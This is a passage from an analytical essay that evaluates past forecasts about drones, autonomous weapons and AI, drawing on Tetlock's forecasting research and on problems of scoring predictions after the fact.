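Occupation made almost no difference to scores. Officials and government bodies averaged 0.71 over six claims, executives and investors 0.67 over six, and researchers and think-tank analysts 0.66 over 16. These figures leave out Hambling, a journalist, and the dates that headline writers attributed to Schmidt. Hammes counts as a researcher, but he worked at a Pentagon university. Counting him as an official would lower the officials' average to 0.68 and raise the researchers' to 0.67.

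Occupation explains less than 1 percent of the variation in scores. The way of reasoning explains more, but randomly assigned tags would explain nearly as much.

Whether people stayed within their own field mattered more. The 2015 letter from AI researchers scores 1 for its forecast about what the technology would be able to do, but averages 0.25 on its three scored forecasts about how armies and terrorists would behave.

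Much larger samples also suggest that being an official does little to prevent error. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on a survey in which nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries estimated the chances that statements were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true less than 60 percent of the time. The officials were roughly as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey, and both military and civilian officials were overconfident. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

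The officials answered quickly, so the survey measured their intuitions rather than their considered work, which can be much better. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Speeches and interviews probably fall somewhere between intuition and considered work.

### What the forecasters missed

A forecaster can score well and still miss the most important development, as Lee did with chatbots. Five omissions stand out.

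| Development | Who came closest | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming pushed armies towards autonomous weapons | Hammes, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive | Hammes saw autonomy as a defence against jamming, but not that jamming would take targeting decisions away from people. The directive contained a safeguard, not a forecast |
| Pilots controlled drones through fibre-optic cable | Nobody | Hammes mentioned wire-guided missiles only as an expensive alternative |
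| Software proposed targets on a large scale | Work, and the critics of Project Maven | Work expected software to direct analysts, but did not foresee how little time some would spend on each target. The critics did foresee weaker review |
| Large language models became the main measure of AI leadership | Nobody | Brooks expected a "next big thing" but did not know what it would be |
| The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China | Ding | He described China's dependence on foreign chips but did not predict broad controls |

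Jamming, fibre-optic cables and export controls all involved one side responding to another. A forecaster could not have predicted those responses from falling prices or a count of each country's researchers. Asking what an enemy or rival would do next might have helped, but the forecaster would still have had to guess which of several possible responses it would choose, and fibre-optic cable was not an obvious one.

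Inside knowledge, like Work's knowledge of the Pentagon's plans, can make a trend look obvious. Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists and joined Google in 2013, recalls that as early as 2012 quite a few people there wanted the company to invest heavily in deep learning. But inside knowledge is not enough to predict well. Luu also mentions Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who knew the industry well but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share.

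Missing large language models was an understandable mistake, because skilled forecasters still underestimated AI in 2022. That year, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, took part in a tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the average probability they gave to the progress AI later made on four tests was 9.7 percent among superforecasters and 24.6 percent among experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

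A list of omissions is a product of hindsight, because it includes only developments that turned out to matter. The forecasters of 2015 also ignored many possible developments that never happened, and they deserve some credit for that, but there is no good way to count those developments. Wirtz and George complain in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* that intelligence scholars have spent relatively little time on why important developments escape notice altogether.

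### Tetlock and the forecasting tournaments

The best-known research on expert forecasts is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His long study of political forecasts covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts (Long Now Foundation, 2007). Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position.

Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances. They beat a group of undergraduates but lost to simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Experience and subject knowledge made little difference to their accuracy, but style of thinking mattered. Tetlock used the name "hedgehogs" for people who apply one big idea to everything and "foxes" for people who combine many smaller ideas. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates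 by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory required and hedgehogs by 19 percent.

That agrees with the small effect of occupation on forecasts about weapons and AI, but Tetlock's term "fox" describes how a person generally thinks, while a tag describes the main argument for one forecast. Hammes had one big idea, that cheap and numerous weapons would beat expensive ones, and he still averaged 0.63. He scored worst when he extended the idea to jamming.

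*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) is a closer parallel. It analysed the written reasons people gave in forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters weighed opposing arguments more, wrote more about the past and more often used comparison classes (sets of similar cases that show how often something happens). Asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile within about three months, one forecaster tried to guess what Kim Jong Un was thinking, while another noted when the last launch had been.

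An earlier tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, produced similar evidence. Forecasters recorded which parts of their training they had used. Forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best tag, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This is a large difference, and lower scores are better. But people may find comparison classes more easily for questions that are easier to predict anyway.

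Randomised experiments avoid this problem and show a smaller effect. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent. Muehlhauser found very few studies of long-range forecasting that allowed confident conclusions about what made forecasts accurate. Nobody assigned Hammes to study prices or Lee to study data, so their scores have the problem that randomised experiments avoid.

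Cady and Etzioni came fairly close to using a comparison class by extending a trend from several years of data, though none of the six ways of reasoning is quite the same as using one. Historical analogy looks similar but usually relies on one memorable case, which cannot show how often something happens. Incentive reasoning is closer to guessing what Kim is thinking, yet it did well on three claims. Most of those claims had ten years to come true, and incentives may be a better guide to what an army will eventually do than to what it will do within three months.

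Tournament questions typically cover a year or less, so they reveal little about ten-year forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Only 15 people counted as nuclear specialists, and Tetlock and his colleagues had chosen slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

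A nuclear weapons programme takes many years and leaves visible signs. But engineers can change a drone's radio or software within weeks, so detailed knowledge of the drones of 2015 was less useful for predicting those of 2025. Specialists probably had a better chance of predicting developments in chip factories, which take years and a lot of money to build. Ding's largely correct account of China's weakness in chips fits this.

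In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but there was no good evidence that it beat extending the trend. Nobody can take a useful median of the mid-2010s forecasts, because people rarely answered the same question in the same terms.

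Tetlock also says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that people predict too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. All six claims that scored 0 predicted a change that did not happen by the deadline. But most of the claims that succeeded also predicted change, because forecasts that things will stay the same rarely make headlines.

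### Scoring after the event

A serious objection to all these scores is that scorers who already know the outcome can arrange the evidence to suit the explanation they prefer. For example, one admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cited a list of his predictions as showing that 86 percent were right, but Luu checked the list and got 7 percent.

The choice of which predictions to score can bias the results. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the media prefer experts who claim to know more than they do. Famous quotations are therefore not a fair sample of what people thought in 2015. Searching for overlooked predictions that came true creates the opposite bias. Luu found that none of the futurists on an existing list had done well, then added more accurate forecasters from memory, and admits that this could distort the comparison. The blog Cold Takes assessed science-fiction writers' predictions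 more favorably, but acknowledged that there is no clear standard for a good success rate.

Explanations are even easier than scores to adjust after the fact. The idea that an organisation's target is a good forecast when the organisation controls the outcome fits all six scored claims, but it was drawn from those same claims. A fair test would apply it to other targets from the same years, such as those for driverless cars or chip production, before checking whether they were met.

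Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to events that happened than they actually had. They also often argued that a failed prediction had nearly come true, but almost none made the same allowance for people who had disagreed with them. Forecasters can use this kind of argument to claim partial credit, so scorers should apply the same standard for partial credit to forecasts they like and forecasts they dislike.

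Several remedies would help:

- Choose statements by a fixed rule, such as every dated forecast in a set of hearings and journals, instead of by fame.
- Have someone who does not know the outcomes reword and tag the claims.
- Recalculate the results with disputed outcomes reversed. When Tetlock and colleagues pretended that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage barely changed.
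- Ask people with opposing theories to agree in advance on what each expects and which results would change their minds.

The last of these would also make it clearer what a successful forecast proves. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) warns that a theorist's forecasting skill is weak evidence of whether the theory is true. A good forecaster may succeed by ignoring the theory when it gives a silly answer.

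It is hard to find someone to tag forecasts about drones who doesn't already know about the war in Ukraine. Software could do some of the tagging. Karvetski and colleagues trained a program on 200 written explanations to recognise comparison classes, and it could then label many more without any information about how the forecasts had turned out. A modern language model would interpret the arguments better, but its training data also covers the outcomes. Removing names and dates from the forecasts would help, although the model might still recognise a famous line such as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
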